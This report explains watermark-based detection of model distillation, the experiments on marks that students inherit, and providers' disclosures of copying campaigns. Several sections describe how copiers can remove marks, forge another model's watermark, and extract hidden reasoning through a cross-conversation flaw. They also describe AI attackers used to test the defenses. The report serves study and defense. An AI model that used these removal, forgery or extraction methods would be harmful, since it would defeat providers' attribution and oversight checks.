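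The watermark probably caused the pattern. Anthropic's detector could show whether Fable's answers carry a mark, but not whether the mark caused the pattern. Only approved organisations can use the detector. A court examining a suspected copy would face the same difficulty, and would have to rely on the provider's own test or on an expert given access by the provider.

### Testing a suspected student

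Sander and colleagues tested the harder case, in which only part of a student's training data is watermarked. Their teacher was Llama-2-chat-7B with a green-list watermark, using γ = 0.25, δ = 3 and a hash of the two preceding tokens. They gave it an instruction and three examples and had it write more, producing 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, or about 14 million tokens. They made an unmarked set in the same way and mixed the two so that 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the data was watermarked. They then trained a student, Llama-1-7B, on each mixture for three passes.

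The ordinary watermark test works poorly on arbitrary text from the student. The green list after "the weather" is unrelated to the list after "my uncle", so the student shows the bias only after phrases that appeared in the marked text it was trained on. Most of its output consists of other phrases, which add noise to the test. The provider therefore has to steer the student towards phrases that the teacher used. How well it can do this depends on two kinds of access.

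How the provider runs the test depends on its access to the student. If the student's weights are public, the provider can feed it marked text from the teacher and record which token it predicts next at each position. Each position recreates a context in which the student could have learned the mark. If the provider can only query the student, it has to prompt the student, collect the answers and score the tokens that follow phrases common in the teacher's marked text.

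The provider may also know what the copier collected, for example because all the queries came from one account and the provider kept the answers. It can then test the student on those answers. If the copier used many accounts to avoid notice, the provider has to generate new marked text of a similar kind and hope that its phrases overlap with those in the collected answers. Sander and colleagues consider this second case more realistic.

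| Access to the student | Provider has the copier's answers | Provider doesn't have them |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of the data marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Queries only | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p around 10⁻⁵ with 10% marked |

Partial records also help. With public weights and 5% of the data marked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when one in a thousand of the provider's stored answers had gone into the student's training, and about 10⁻¹⁶ when one in twenty had. A provider that keeps its logs can therefore get much stronger evidence than one that deletes them, though keeping customers' conversations raises privacy problems.

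The test with queries alone used 600,000 scored tokens, which took around 10,000 queries. The owner of a suspected copy could notice so many queries and block them, just as the original provider might have blocked the copier. A company that releases the copy's weights can't prevent the test this way.

The trace was stronger when the student fitted its data more closely. When all the data was marked, one pass through it gave a p-value of about 10⁻²¹ and four passes gave about 10⁻³⁵. Training only a small set of added weights, which takes less computation, left a weaker trace. The teacher's size made little difference, and versions with 13 and 65 billion weights gave almost the same result as the one with 7 billion.

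The subject of the test text mattered much more. In a separate experiment, a student trained on marked English text gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ on English prompts. On prompts in four other languages, the values ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². A provider that doesn't know which skill the copier wanted should therefore test several kinds of text and combine the results, or it could miss a strong mark by testing the wrong kind.

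### Why repeated tokens must be dropped

These tiny p-values are valid only if the green tokens are independent of one another, like coin tosses. Repetition breaks this condition. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a text that keeps mentioning Barack Obama. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", every mention adds a green token, even though the key set that color only once.

Suppose an innocent student writes 1,000 tokens, and 200 of them are the same green token after the same word. A quarter of the other 800 are green by chance, so the total is 400 green tokens instead of the expected 250. The resulting z of 11 looks like overwhelming proof of copying. If the provider counts the repeated pair only once, 201 of 801 tokens are green, and z is almost zero.

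Language models repeat themselves a lot, so the same phrases will recur many times in a test on hundreds of thousands of tokens. Sander and colleagues therefore score each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. The provider's prompts also contain marked text, and a student that quotes its prompt will reproduce the mark even if it never trained on it. To avoid counting such copies, the researchers also skip a token if the tokens before it have already appeared in the prompt or, when the student's weights are public, earlier in the text the student is reading.

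They checked both rules on a student trained only on unmarked answers. A valid test should give such a student an average p-value of about 0.5. With both rules, the average was 0.42 for the test by queries and 0.46 for the test with public weights. Without the second rule, the test by queries gave the same student a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. An expert witness who skipped this rule could present seemingly near-certain evidence against a company that had copied nothing.

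An older kind of mark, which replaces words with chosen synonyms, failed for a similar reason. Its test assumes that each synonym has a fixed frequency in ordinary text. When Sander and colleagues ran the original code for the test on 1,000 lines of unmarked text, it returned a p-value of 9 × 10⁻¹³.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a smaller flaw in the z-score, which raises more false alarms than its formula predicts. Sander and colleagues instead calculate their p-values from the binomial distribution, which gives exact probabilities for a count of independent events. The choice matters little when z is close to zero, but an accusation will usually depend on very small p-values, where approximations are least reliable.

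### Choosing tokens that teach the mark

The green list was designed to identify text, so any trace it leaves in a student is a by-product. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen that trace without making the answers worse. They adapted antidistillation sampling, which uses a proxy model to find tokens that would make a student perform worse. In their version, the proxy model finds tokens that would make a student write more green tokens.

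The ordinary green list raises the score of every green token by the same amount, including thousands that no sensible writer would use at that point. Raising those can spoil the answer, and a student would rarely learn to write them anyway. Xu and colleagues instead adjust the score of each token x by an amount proportional to

$$\Delta(x)=q(x)\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}[x\text{ is green}]-L\bigr)$$

where q(x) is the probability that the proxy gives to the token, L is the total probability that it gives to green tokens, and the symbol 𝟙 is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one.

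Suppose the proxy gives "add" 50%, "sum" 30% and "total" 10%, with other red tokens sharing the last 10%. If "add" and "total" are green, L is 0.6. The adjustment is then +0.20 for "add", +0.04 for "total" and −0.18 for "sum". It mostly affects the choice between "add" and "sum", which a student will face often and where either word will do.

The formula is an approximation, because the exact calculation is too slow to do for every word. Xu and colleagues simplify it by assuming that training can shift every token's score equally easily. They prove this for the case where only the proxy's last layer is trainable and rely on experiments for other cases.

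To test a student, they measure g, the average share of green tokens that it produces, or the average probability that it gives them if its weights are public. They do this over n contexts that end in different tokens, for the same reason that Sander and colleagues drop repeats. The p-value is then at most

$$p=\exp\bigl(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\bigr)$$

This bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average will differ from its expected value by a given amount. It is more cautious than the z-score. For the student with 28% green tokens where 25% is expected, 10,000 contexts give a bound of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2 × 10⁻¹² from the z-score. But the bound holds for any number of contexts and doesn't depend on the bell-curve approximation. When Xu and colleagues tested 100 students trained on unmarked answers, the share of false alarms stayed below the bound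 at every threshold.

In the main experiment on antidistillation fingerprinting, a teacher model with 7 billion weights answered 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and student models with 3 billion weights trained on the answers. When both methods left the teacher equally accurate, the test for copying gave a p-value of 0.01 with antidistillation fingerprinting and 0.09 with the plain green list. That is an improvement, but 0.01 is still weak evidence for an accusation. A provider that tested 1,000 innocent models at that threshold could flag about ten of them.

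These p-values are far larger than those of Sander and colleagues, probably because the students saw much less marked text and trained on it only once. In the most realistic version of the experiment, the provider could only query the student, didn't have its training data and had used a proxy from a different model family. Fingerprinting then identified 55 of 100 marked students without flagging any of 100 unmarked ones, while the plain green list identified 24. With only 100 unmarked students, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%.

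The watermark also considerably reduced the teacher's accuracy, which was 67% on GSM8K at the setting used for that comparison, against about 80% with a weaker mark. Few providers could accept such a loss for all their customers. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers to suspicious requests, which again depends on detecting those requests. They found that the trace faded as the share of marked answers in the training data fell.

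### What the mark costs the copier

If a watermark affects only the choice between words that suit the answer equally well, the student model should learn as much from marked answers as from unmarked ones. Sander and colleagues checked this by evaluating their student models on MMLU and four other tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Student | MMLU (%) | Average of the four other tests (%) |
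|---|---|---|
| Before training on the teacher's answers | 28.4 | 15.7 |
| Trained with none of the answers marked | 33.6 | 15.8 |
| 5% marked | 34.7 | 15.9 |
| 50% marked | 35.0 | 15.5 |
| All marked | 31.0 | 15.7 |

The scores in the last column are nearly identical to each other and to the score from before training, so those four tests can't show whether the mark interfered with learning. Only MMLU shows that the students learned anything. On that test, the student with fully marked data gained half as much as the one with unmarked data, but the student with half its data marked gained the most. With larger teachers, the student trained on fully marked answers reached 32.9% and 33.8%. These differences look more like noise than consistent harm from the mark, though a strong mark could cause a small loss. Xu and colleagues found that a strong green-list mark lowered their students' accuracy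 in mathematics, but their own method had almost no effect when the proxy was the same model as the student.

A watermark strong enough to impair a student model would also be strong enough for paying customers to notice, and the marks now in Gemini and Claude are designed to go unnoticed. A copier who trains on marked answers should therefore get essentially the same student as it would from unmarked ones. The mark gives the copier a reason to refrain only if it expects someone to run the test and act on the result.

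## Experiments that remove, forge or misread the evidence

A copier that expects a watermark test may be able to remove the mark rather than stop copying. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* Their teacher, GLM-4-9b-chat, an open model with 9 billion weights, wrote 200,000 question-and-answer pairs under each watermark setting, using either a green list (γ = 0.5, δ = 3) or SynthID-Text. The researchers trained two students, Llama-7b and the newer but smaller Llama-3.2-1b, on the pairs for three passes, then looked for the mark in text the students wrote from unrelated prompts. Both marks were fairly strong; the version of SynthID-Text they used, for example, gives up some text quality for a clearer signal.

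### How far back the hash looks

Both watermarks hash the preceding tokens to decide which next tokens to favour. The number of tokens hashed largely determined whether Llama-7b inherited the watermark. The table shows the median p-value for a million tokens of Llama-7b's output.

| Preceding tokens in the hash | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same list everywhere) | 6 × 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰²⁸ |
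| 1 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵³⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁸⁷ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the window covers the token the model is choosing and the three before it, and neither mark is detectable. The student has to learn the bias separately for each context. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 possible contexts of one token, about a billion of two and 33 trillion of three, so a student will have seen few of the longer ones in training. Pan and colleagues found almost no inherited bias after phrases rarer than about one in 20,000 in the training data.

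Whether the watermark is inherited also depends on which model is the student. Llama-3.2-1b did inherit SynthID-Text when its hash used two preceding tokens, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻³² for a million tokens.

Google DeepMind's published experiments on SynthID-Text used a hash of the last four tokens, one more than the longest hash in the table. If the watermarks now used in Gemini and Claude have similar settings, this test might well find no trace of them in a student trained on 200,000 of those models' answers. A trace could still be detectable if the student were trained on far more answers, or if the test steered it towards the teacher's own phrases.

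A provider could choose a shorter hash, but Gu and colleagues note that this makes the text more repetitive. It could also look back two tokens but hash only one of them. In Llama-7b, two marks of this kind gave p-values of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ and 4 × 10⁻³⁹ for a million tokens, compared with 2 × 10⁻²³ for the ordinary green list, which hashes both. However, a pattern that is easier for a student to learn is also easier for a copier to estimate and remove.

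### Removing the mark

Pan and colleagues tried three ways of removing the watermark. The simplest was to have the paraphrasing model DIPPER rewrite the answers before training. In the second, they estimated which tokens the watermark favoured and steered the paraphraser away from them. In the third, they left the answers alone and used the same kind of estimate to correct the trained student's word choices as it generated text. Neither estimate required the key, the detector or any knowledge of which watermark the provider had used.

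The table shows results for Llama-7b when the hash covered one preceding token, with p-values for 30,000 tokens. Before training on the teacher's answers, the student scored 2.64 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

| Treatment | Green list, p-value | Green list, MT-Bench | SynthID-Text, p-value | SynthID-Text, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4.24 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 | 0.015 | 3.05 |
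| Paraphrasing aimed at the mark | 0.74 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 2.84 |
| Correcting the finished student | 0.012 | 4.02 | 0.044 | 4.12 |
| No watermark to begin with | 0.36 | 3.99 | 0.31 | 3.99 |

Paraphrasing that targeted the watermark removed it, but also erased most of the student's gain on MT-Bench. Correcting the student after training to cancel the watermark kept nearly all of the gain. This is possible because the watermark depends only on the last token or two, while knowledge depends on the whole passage.

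Pan and colleagues describe the removal as complete, but a trace seems to have remained. For the green list, the corrected student's p-value was 0.099 with 10,000 tokens, 0.034 with 20,000 and 0.012 with 30,000. The corresponding z-scores are 1.3, 1.8 and 2.2. They grow with the square root of the amount of text, as expected if the student still wrote slightly too many green tokens. If that trend continued, 300,000 tokens would give a z-score of about 7 and a p-value below one in a trillion. Sander and colleagues scored twice that many tokens in their test by queries. Llama-3.2-1b showed no such trend for the same mark, so a provider couldn't count on finding a trace.

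The correction also works only while the student generates text and doesn't change its weights. If the copier publishes the weights, the provider can run the student without the correction and test it as usual. A company that keeps its copy behind an API avoids this problem, though the correction adds about seven milliseconds per token.

Further training can also remove a mark, even unintentionally. Gu and colleagues trained students that had learned a watermark on ordinary web text, and the mark faded. A company copying a model would probably train its student further anyway, although reinforcement learning may affect the mark differently.

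A copier can apply the correction developed by Pan and colleagues without knowing whether the answers are watermarked. When they applied it to student models trained on unmarked answers, no test score fell by more than 2.5%. Copiers could therefore use it as a routine precaution, which makes announcing a watermark a weaker deterrent.

### Learning from several marked teachers

Using several teachers can also weaken the marks. In an extreme case, Pan and colleagues gave two teachers opposite green lists, so every token that was green for one was red for the other. Each teacher wrote half of the training data. The two biases cancelled out in the student, and the p-value for 10,000 tokens rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 0.28 for one key and 0.72 for the other. Competing providers choose their keys independently, so their marks would almost never cancel this completely.

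A more realistic test combined one teacher that used a green list with another that used SynthID-Text. The p-value for the green list was 6 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 4 × 10⁻²⁸ when it covered all the data. For SynthID-Text it was 0.003, compared with 7 × 10⁻¹¹. Some of the evidence probably weakened because each mark now covered only half the data. Adding more teachers with random keys, while keeping the total amount of data the same, made the marks progressively harder to detect, but the student's MT-Bench score held steady. A copier that spreads its queries over enough providers might therefore leave none of them with usable evidence.

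### Why a thousand queries left no mark

Sometimes there is nothing to remove. The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues tested three marks on students trained with 1,000 queries: a green list, GINSEW and antidistillation fingerprinting. GINSEW's signal was practically zero in every student, marked or not. The best p-value for antidistillation fingerprinting was 0.88. The green list gave these p-values:

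| Copying method | Student trained on unmarked answers | Student trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The QEDKS student trained on marked answers scored almost the same as the one trained on unmarked answers, so something other than the watermark must have produced both results. Liu and colleagues don't identify the cause. A provider that had tested only the first student would have reported overwhelming evidence, even though the test wasn't working.

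In a real dispute, the provider can't retrain the suspect's model on unmarked answers for comparison, but it could repeat the test with thousands of random keys it has never used. If the suspect's text also gives tiny p-values for many of those keys, the test is faulty.

The missing marks are consistent with the tiny p-values in earlier experiments, because the conditions were very different. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 answers, while Sander and colleagues used 100,000 and Pan and colleagues 200,000. The SeqKD student went through its answers once, which allowed only about 30 adjustments to its weights. Training also changed only a small set of added weights, a method that Sander and colleagues had found to leave a weaker trace. The mark itself was weaker too, with δ = 2 instead of the 3 used in the earlier experiments.

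The green list in the benchmark also used a four-token window. Pan and colleagues found no inherited green-list mark at that length even with 200 times as many answers, so more queries might not have helped. The provider's access also matters. The smallest p-values that Sander and colleagues reported for partly marked data came from tests where the provider had both the student's weights and the copier's training answers, whereas Liu and colleagues tested their students on separate prompts. An inherited mark is therefore most useful against large-scale copying, and a copier who needs only a thousand answers may leave no trace.

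Liu and colleagues also rewrote the marked answers before training, this time with the Llama models. They point out that a lower score after rewriting doesn't show that rewriting removed the mark if the student never inherited it. But rewriting did make the student worse. With green-list answers, paraphrasing by DIPPER lowered the student's fidelity from 0.377 to 0.173 and its accuracy by two points. Translating the answers into French and back lowered fidelity to 0.088 and accuracy by more than nine points.

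A thief who wants a capable product could accept the loss of fidelity from paraphrasing, and the two-point loss of accuracy is within this benchmark's variation between runs. Pan and colleagues found a much larger loss on MT-Bench, where the student has to write its answers, unlike in most of the first benchmark's accuracy tests.

### Writing in another model's watermark

A student that has inherited a watermark can produce text that appears to come from its teacher. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this with Llama 2-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests. They collected its watermarked answers, discarded the refusals, and trained Alpaca, a less cautious model, on the rest. On a set of harmful questions, Llama 2-Chat gave no harmful answers, while the trained Alpaca gave them 71% of the time. The median p-value for Llama 2-Chat's watermark in those harmful answers was 0.002. That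 is weak evidence for a single answer, but testing many answers together would give a far smaller p-value.

In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) made the forgery stronger. They estimated the mark's bias from a student trained on about 10,000 marked texts, then added that bias to the word choices of an unmarked model. The table shows how often the detector accepted real and forged text when Llama 3.1 8B was the victim and Llama 3.2 3B the forger. The threshold was meant to flag one in a thousand unmarked texts.

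| Watermark and task | Victim's own text | Forged text |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, creative writing | 70% | 85% |
| Green list, book reports | 65% | 51% |
| SynthID-Text, creative writing | 96% | 80% |
| SynthID-Text, book reports | – | 8% |

An and colleagues conclude that their method can imitate such marks in general, but the last row doesn't support this. With a smaller pair of models, forgery of SynthID-Text in book reports succeeded only 1% of the time. The other figures are also uncertain. *DITTO* reports both 85% and 64% for what appears to be the same test, and the detector flagged up to 10% of the unmarked models' passages instead of 0.1%. Still, forged creative writing passed far more often than unmarked text. When the victim came from a different family of models, GPT-OSS or Phi-4, the detector accepted 35% to 42% of the forged green-list texts.

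Forgery can also confuse a dispute over copying. Suppose a rival trains a model to write with provider A's watermark and posts its text online. A third company trains its own model on that text, and the model picks up A's watermark even though the company never used A's model or its answers. Gu and colleagues advise using watermarks only to detect that a machine wrote a text, not to blame a particular model.

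### False accusations by the owner

A dishonest accuser can also forge evidence of copying, though earlier research had mostly focused on thieves who destroy it. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined methods for proving that a suspect's model derives from the accuser's. These methods typically use special inputs to which both models respond in the same unusual way. The accuser can look for inputs that cause many independently trained models to make the same mistake, then present the shared mistakes as proof of theft. These false claims succeeded against every method of this general form that the researchers tested, and also worked against Amazon's image-recognition service Rekognition.

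Watermark tests are less exposed to this trick, because a random key is unrelated to the mistakes that models have in common. But an accuser that could choose the key afterwards could frame an innocent model without the trick. If it tried a million random keys on the model's text, about one would give a p-value below one in a million by chance. The provider therefore needs to fix its key before the alleged copying, for example by depositing it with a third party. It should also fix the prompts and the scoring rule before testing the suspect, or it could try many versions of the test and report only the strongest result.

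False accusations harm innocent companies and also weaken deterrence. In slides on the same paper, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that preventing or detecting model theft appears infeasible against strong but realistic attackers, and present proof of ownership as a way to deter them. But a penalty deters companies only if they can usually avoid it by not copying. Suppose a copier has probability p of receiving a penalty S, and an innocent company has probability q of receiving it by mistake. Not copying then lowers a company's expected penalty by (p − q) × S, rather than p × S. If p is 50% and q is 10%, false accusations reduce the deterrent effect by a fifth.

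### Innocent ways to acquire a mark

Even an honest accuser with a sound test can misread the result, because a company can train on watermarked text without having copied another company's model. People post chatbot answers on web pages and forums, where other companies' crawlers collect them. Researchers also publish datasets of chatbot conversations, such as LMSYS-Chat-1M. A developer who trains on the answers in such a dataset may never have had an account with the model's provider.

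A mark can also reach a model through contractors, because some of the people a company pays to write example answers may secretly use a chatbot. Customers also paste one chatbot's answers into another, whose owner may then train on the conversations. And a company's model may pick up a mark second-hand if the company trains it on text from a model that had inherited the mark.

Sander and colleagues detected a watermark at p below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of a student's fine-tuning data carried it and the weights were public. In a set of 100,000 answers, that is 5,000 marked ones, which careless contractors could easily supply. The same number would probably be much harder to detect among the billions of documents used to train a model from scratch.

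This problem will probably get worse as watermarked text becomes more common online, because more honest companies' models will carry traces of someone else's mark.

### What a small p-value establishes

Gu and colleagues define the p-value under the assumption that the text is independent of the watermarking procedure with a particular key. A p-value of 10⁻¹² means that independent text would show a signal at least this strong once in a trillion tests, provided that the test's other assumptions hold. A valid result that small is excellent evidence that a suspected student learned from watermarked text.

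Deliberate copying, a contaminated dataset and a forged mark can all produce the same signal, and the p-value alone can't distinguish them. A p-value of 10⁻¹² therefore doesn't mean that the chance of innocence is one in a trillion. Suppose an outsider thinks, before the test, that deliberate copying and accidental contamination are equally likely ways for the student to have acquired a mark. If both would produce an equally strong signal, the outsider should still consider them equally likely afterwards, whether the p-value is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹².

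The p-value also doesn't account for the chance that someone made a mistake. A leaked key, a mislabelled file or a fault in the scoring program is far more likely than one in a trillion. Once the p-value is that small, having a second laboratory repeat the test would add more confidence than reducing the p-value further.

To help distinguish copying from contamination, the provider could compare the student's response to two sets of marked answers on similar subjects, one it sent to the suspicious accounts and one it sent elsewhere. A much stronger signal on the first set would make web scraping an unlikely explanation. The provider would need to have kept its logs, and the comparison still wouldn't show who controlled the accounts.

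### Sturdier marks and tests without watermarks

One response to these attacks is to design marks that are harder to lose. ReasMark, which Lv, Zhou and colleagues published in July 2026, is a watermark for identifying the source of a model's reasoning after distillation. Reasoning is a sensible place for a mark because many copiers want to keep it. Liu and colleagues cite ReasMark but didn't include it in their benchmark. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that a provider can also embed a mark by rewriting the reasoning before release, and detect it in student models with essentially no false alarms. A low false-alarm rate means the test rarely detects a mark that isn't there, but a model could still have picked up the mark through innocent exposure to marked text.

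Another approach is to look for resemblance between the models without marking anything. *DuFFin* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares a suspect model's responses to trigger prompts and knowledge questions with those of the protected model. The tests used public variants of four models, which other people had made by fine-tuning, compression or safety training. *DuFFin* scored above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, for separating these variants from unrelated models.

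It did much worse when Liu and colleagues used its knowledge questions on students trained only on a teacher's answers. They compared three such students with four models that they hadn't trained on those answers. The student scored higher in only 2 of the 12 pairings, whereas a working test would have scored it higher in all 12. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the four other models, scored highest, choosing the same option as the teacher on 70.5% of the questions. The best student did so on 46.7%.

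The two results don't necessarily conflict. The variants in the original *DuFFin* tests started from the protected model's own weights, so they would keep much of its behavior. A student copied through an API starts from different weights and may learn little about the subjects of the questions, especially from 1,000 answers. The benchmark was also harder because one of the comparison models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was made by Alibaba, which also made the teacher. But even Mistral-7B, from a different company, agreed with the teacher more often than two of the three students did.

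*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2026) traces individual sentences instead. It compares each sentence's probability under the teacher, the trained student and the student before training. A sentence that is likely under the teacher and the trained student, but not under the original student, probably reflects what the student learned from the teacher. This could give more specific evidence than an overall similarity score. However, the provider would need to know which model the copier started from and get probabilities from the finished copy, and a company hiding a copy has little reason to provide either.

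## What providers and governments have observed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its model Claude. Its evidence came from its own service records, not from tests on the laboratories' models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the US Senate that April, called Anthropic's report the most detailed of those by the three leading US companies. Google had reported a smaller campaign against Gemini, with over 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder.

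### Three campaigns against Claude

The three laboratories wanted different things from Claude, and Anthropic identified them in slightly different ways. It relied heavily on request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a query, but doesn't say which details revealed who they were.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | What pointed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
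| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their services. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times.

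All this evidence concerns who collected the answers and doesn't directly show that anyone trained a model on them, which an inherited watermark could show. The disclosure mentions no watermark, and Anthropic only began marking Claude's text that August. The records were still enough for Anthropic to close accounts and name the companies. They can also provide evidence much earlier than a watermark test, which needs a finished student model. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

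Some of this copying might leave no watermark. Anthropic found that DeepSeek was using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. If a student model writes ten solutions to a problem and Claude scores each one, the student learns from the scores but trains on its own text, so it has little opportunity to pick up a bias in Claude's word choices. Anthropic adds that laboratories use Claude to write tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the student again trains on its own attempts. A provider that looked only for inherited watermarks could miss both kinds of copying.

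### What a cap on each account can do

Rate limits are an obvious response to millions of unwanted queries. If each account may send L queries a day, a copier with A accounts can collect at most

$$N = L \times A \times D$$

answers in D days. A lower limit therefore doesn't prevent the copier from reaching the same total with more accounts or more time. The totals in Anthropic's disclosure come to an average of about 667 exchanges per account. Spread over a month, that is 22 a day, which a programmer working with Claude could easily send in a morning.

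This table shows what a copier would need to collect 16 million answers under three possible limits.

| Daily limit per account | Days needed with 24,000 accounts | Accounts needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 5,300 |
| 10 | 67 | 53,000 |
| 1 | 667 | 530,000 |

A limit of 100 would hardly have slowed the campaigns, and a limit of one would have made Claude useless to paying customers. Even a limit of ten would have stopped many honest customers before noon, yet a copier could have got around it by roughly doubling the number of accounts and waiting a month.

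Use per account varied widely, however. Anthropic attributes Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges to "hundreds" of accounts, which means an average of at least 3,400 per account, more than five times the overall average of 667. A limit of 667 exchanges per account would have forced Moonshot to use about 5,100 accounts. That many were probably available, since Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

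Limits matter even less for small campaigns. Most student models in the October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 answers, which two accounts could collect at the average rate in Anthropic's disclosure.

### The price of another account

Limits on each account work only if additional accounts are expensive. If an account costs c to obtain and sends n queries before the provider closes it, each answer costs c/n on top of what the provider charges. The following table uses invented prices to show this added cost for 16 million answers.

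| Cost of an account | Closed after 667 queries | Closed after 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.5 million | $3.2 million |
| $200 | $4.8 million | $32 million |

Making accounts ten times as expensive and closing them almost seven times as fast raises the total cost nearly 67-fold, because the two effects multiply. Even $32 million could be a reasonable price for a company trying to build a leading model, but it would deter many smaller copiers.

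Identity checks raise c because the copier has to supply a convincing person or business for each account. Anthropic strengthened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most often. Honest newcomers also have to prove who they are before they can try the product. A provider can limit this burden by asking for more proof only when an account wants to send many queries, but copiers with thousands of small accounts would stay below that threshold.

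Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese laboratory can't open a business account. But many people in China want access for ordinary reasons, which creates a market for resellers. A regional ban can therefore lead a customer who would have signed up under a real company name to use a reseller instead, as one of many anonymous users, so the provider learns less about who is asking.

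Resellers then bring the price of access back down. They open accounts in bulk, spread the cost over many buyers and replace accounts that the provider closes. According to Just Security, when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Resellers also mix copying requests with those of unrelated customers, which makes the copying harder to detect and means that banning an account may cut off people who weren't copying. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required resellers that give customers direct access to its models to get approval first. This gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible, though unapproved resellers may be as willing to ignore the new rule as the old ones.

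OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now also share information about copying, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. If one of them finds a payment card or network address used in a campaign, the others can look for it too. A copier would then lose accounts sooner, lowering n, and would have to use new details for every provider, raising c. But if one company wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer might lose access to all three.

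### A campaign with four prompts per user

OpenAI's post *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes a campaign with far fewer queries per account. According to the post, the operators tried to extract its models' protected reasoning by exploiting a flaw that let them make hidden reasoning from one conversation readable in another. They didn't break the encryption or get into stored conversations.

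The activity began on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. That averages four prompts per user over two days, so no per-user limit loose enough for ordinary customers would have stopped them. A pattern across thousands of accounts revealed the campaign. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation. It banned accounts, tightened sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw.

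OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 16,000 prompts succeeded, and it wasn't sure that all the activity was connected. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot but, as Johnson points out, gave no technical evidence. When CyberScoop, Johnson's publication, asked for more, OpenAI declined for security reasons. That may be a good reason, since explaining how it recognised the operators would help them avoid being recognised again. Still, outsiders have less evidence to judge than Anthropic's disclosure gave them.

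### From 54.0% to 0.2%

OpenAI announced stronger protections for its models' reasoning on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), explains how they work. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their private reasoning, using past successful attacks as examples. One classifier checks requests and another checks the model's output, including the instructions it sends to other software. The newest models also tie each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and discard it if someone changes the earlier messages.

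OpenAI tested these protections by having six AI models attack them. The attackers saw only what a customer would see and could change their approach after each reply. The table shows their average success rate.

| Target | GPT-6 Astra, original protections | GPT-6.2 Astra, new protections |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

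If an attack campaign made 16,000 attempts at these rates, successes in the first row would fall from 8,640 to 32. But the comparison changes both the model and the protections, so it doesn't show how much either contributed. OpenAI has begun applying some of the new protections to the older model, and it could separate the two effects by testing the new protections there. The result also depends on the attackers. The July campaign used a method that OpenAI called novel, and people who discover another new method may do better than the six models did.

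日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI also did not say how often its protections block honest requests. That figure matters because a filter can stop nearly all attackers by refusing almost everything. When Anthropic announced similar measures in October, it said it had cut the amount of reasoning extracted through its own platform by a factor of between ten and more than a hundred, while wrongly blocking less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. At that rate, a service handling a billion requests could still wrongly block up to a million. Anthropic also acknowledged that it charges for blocked requests and had to ask some developers to change their software. OpenAI's customers face similar problems. If a developer's program shortens old messages to save money, the model may lose its reasoning and have to work out the problem again.

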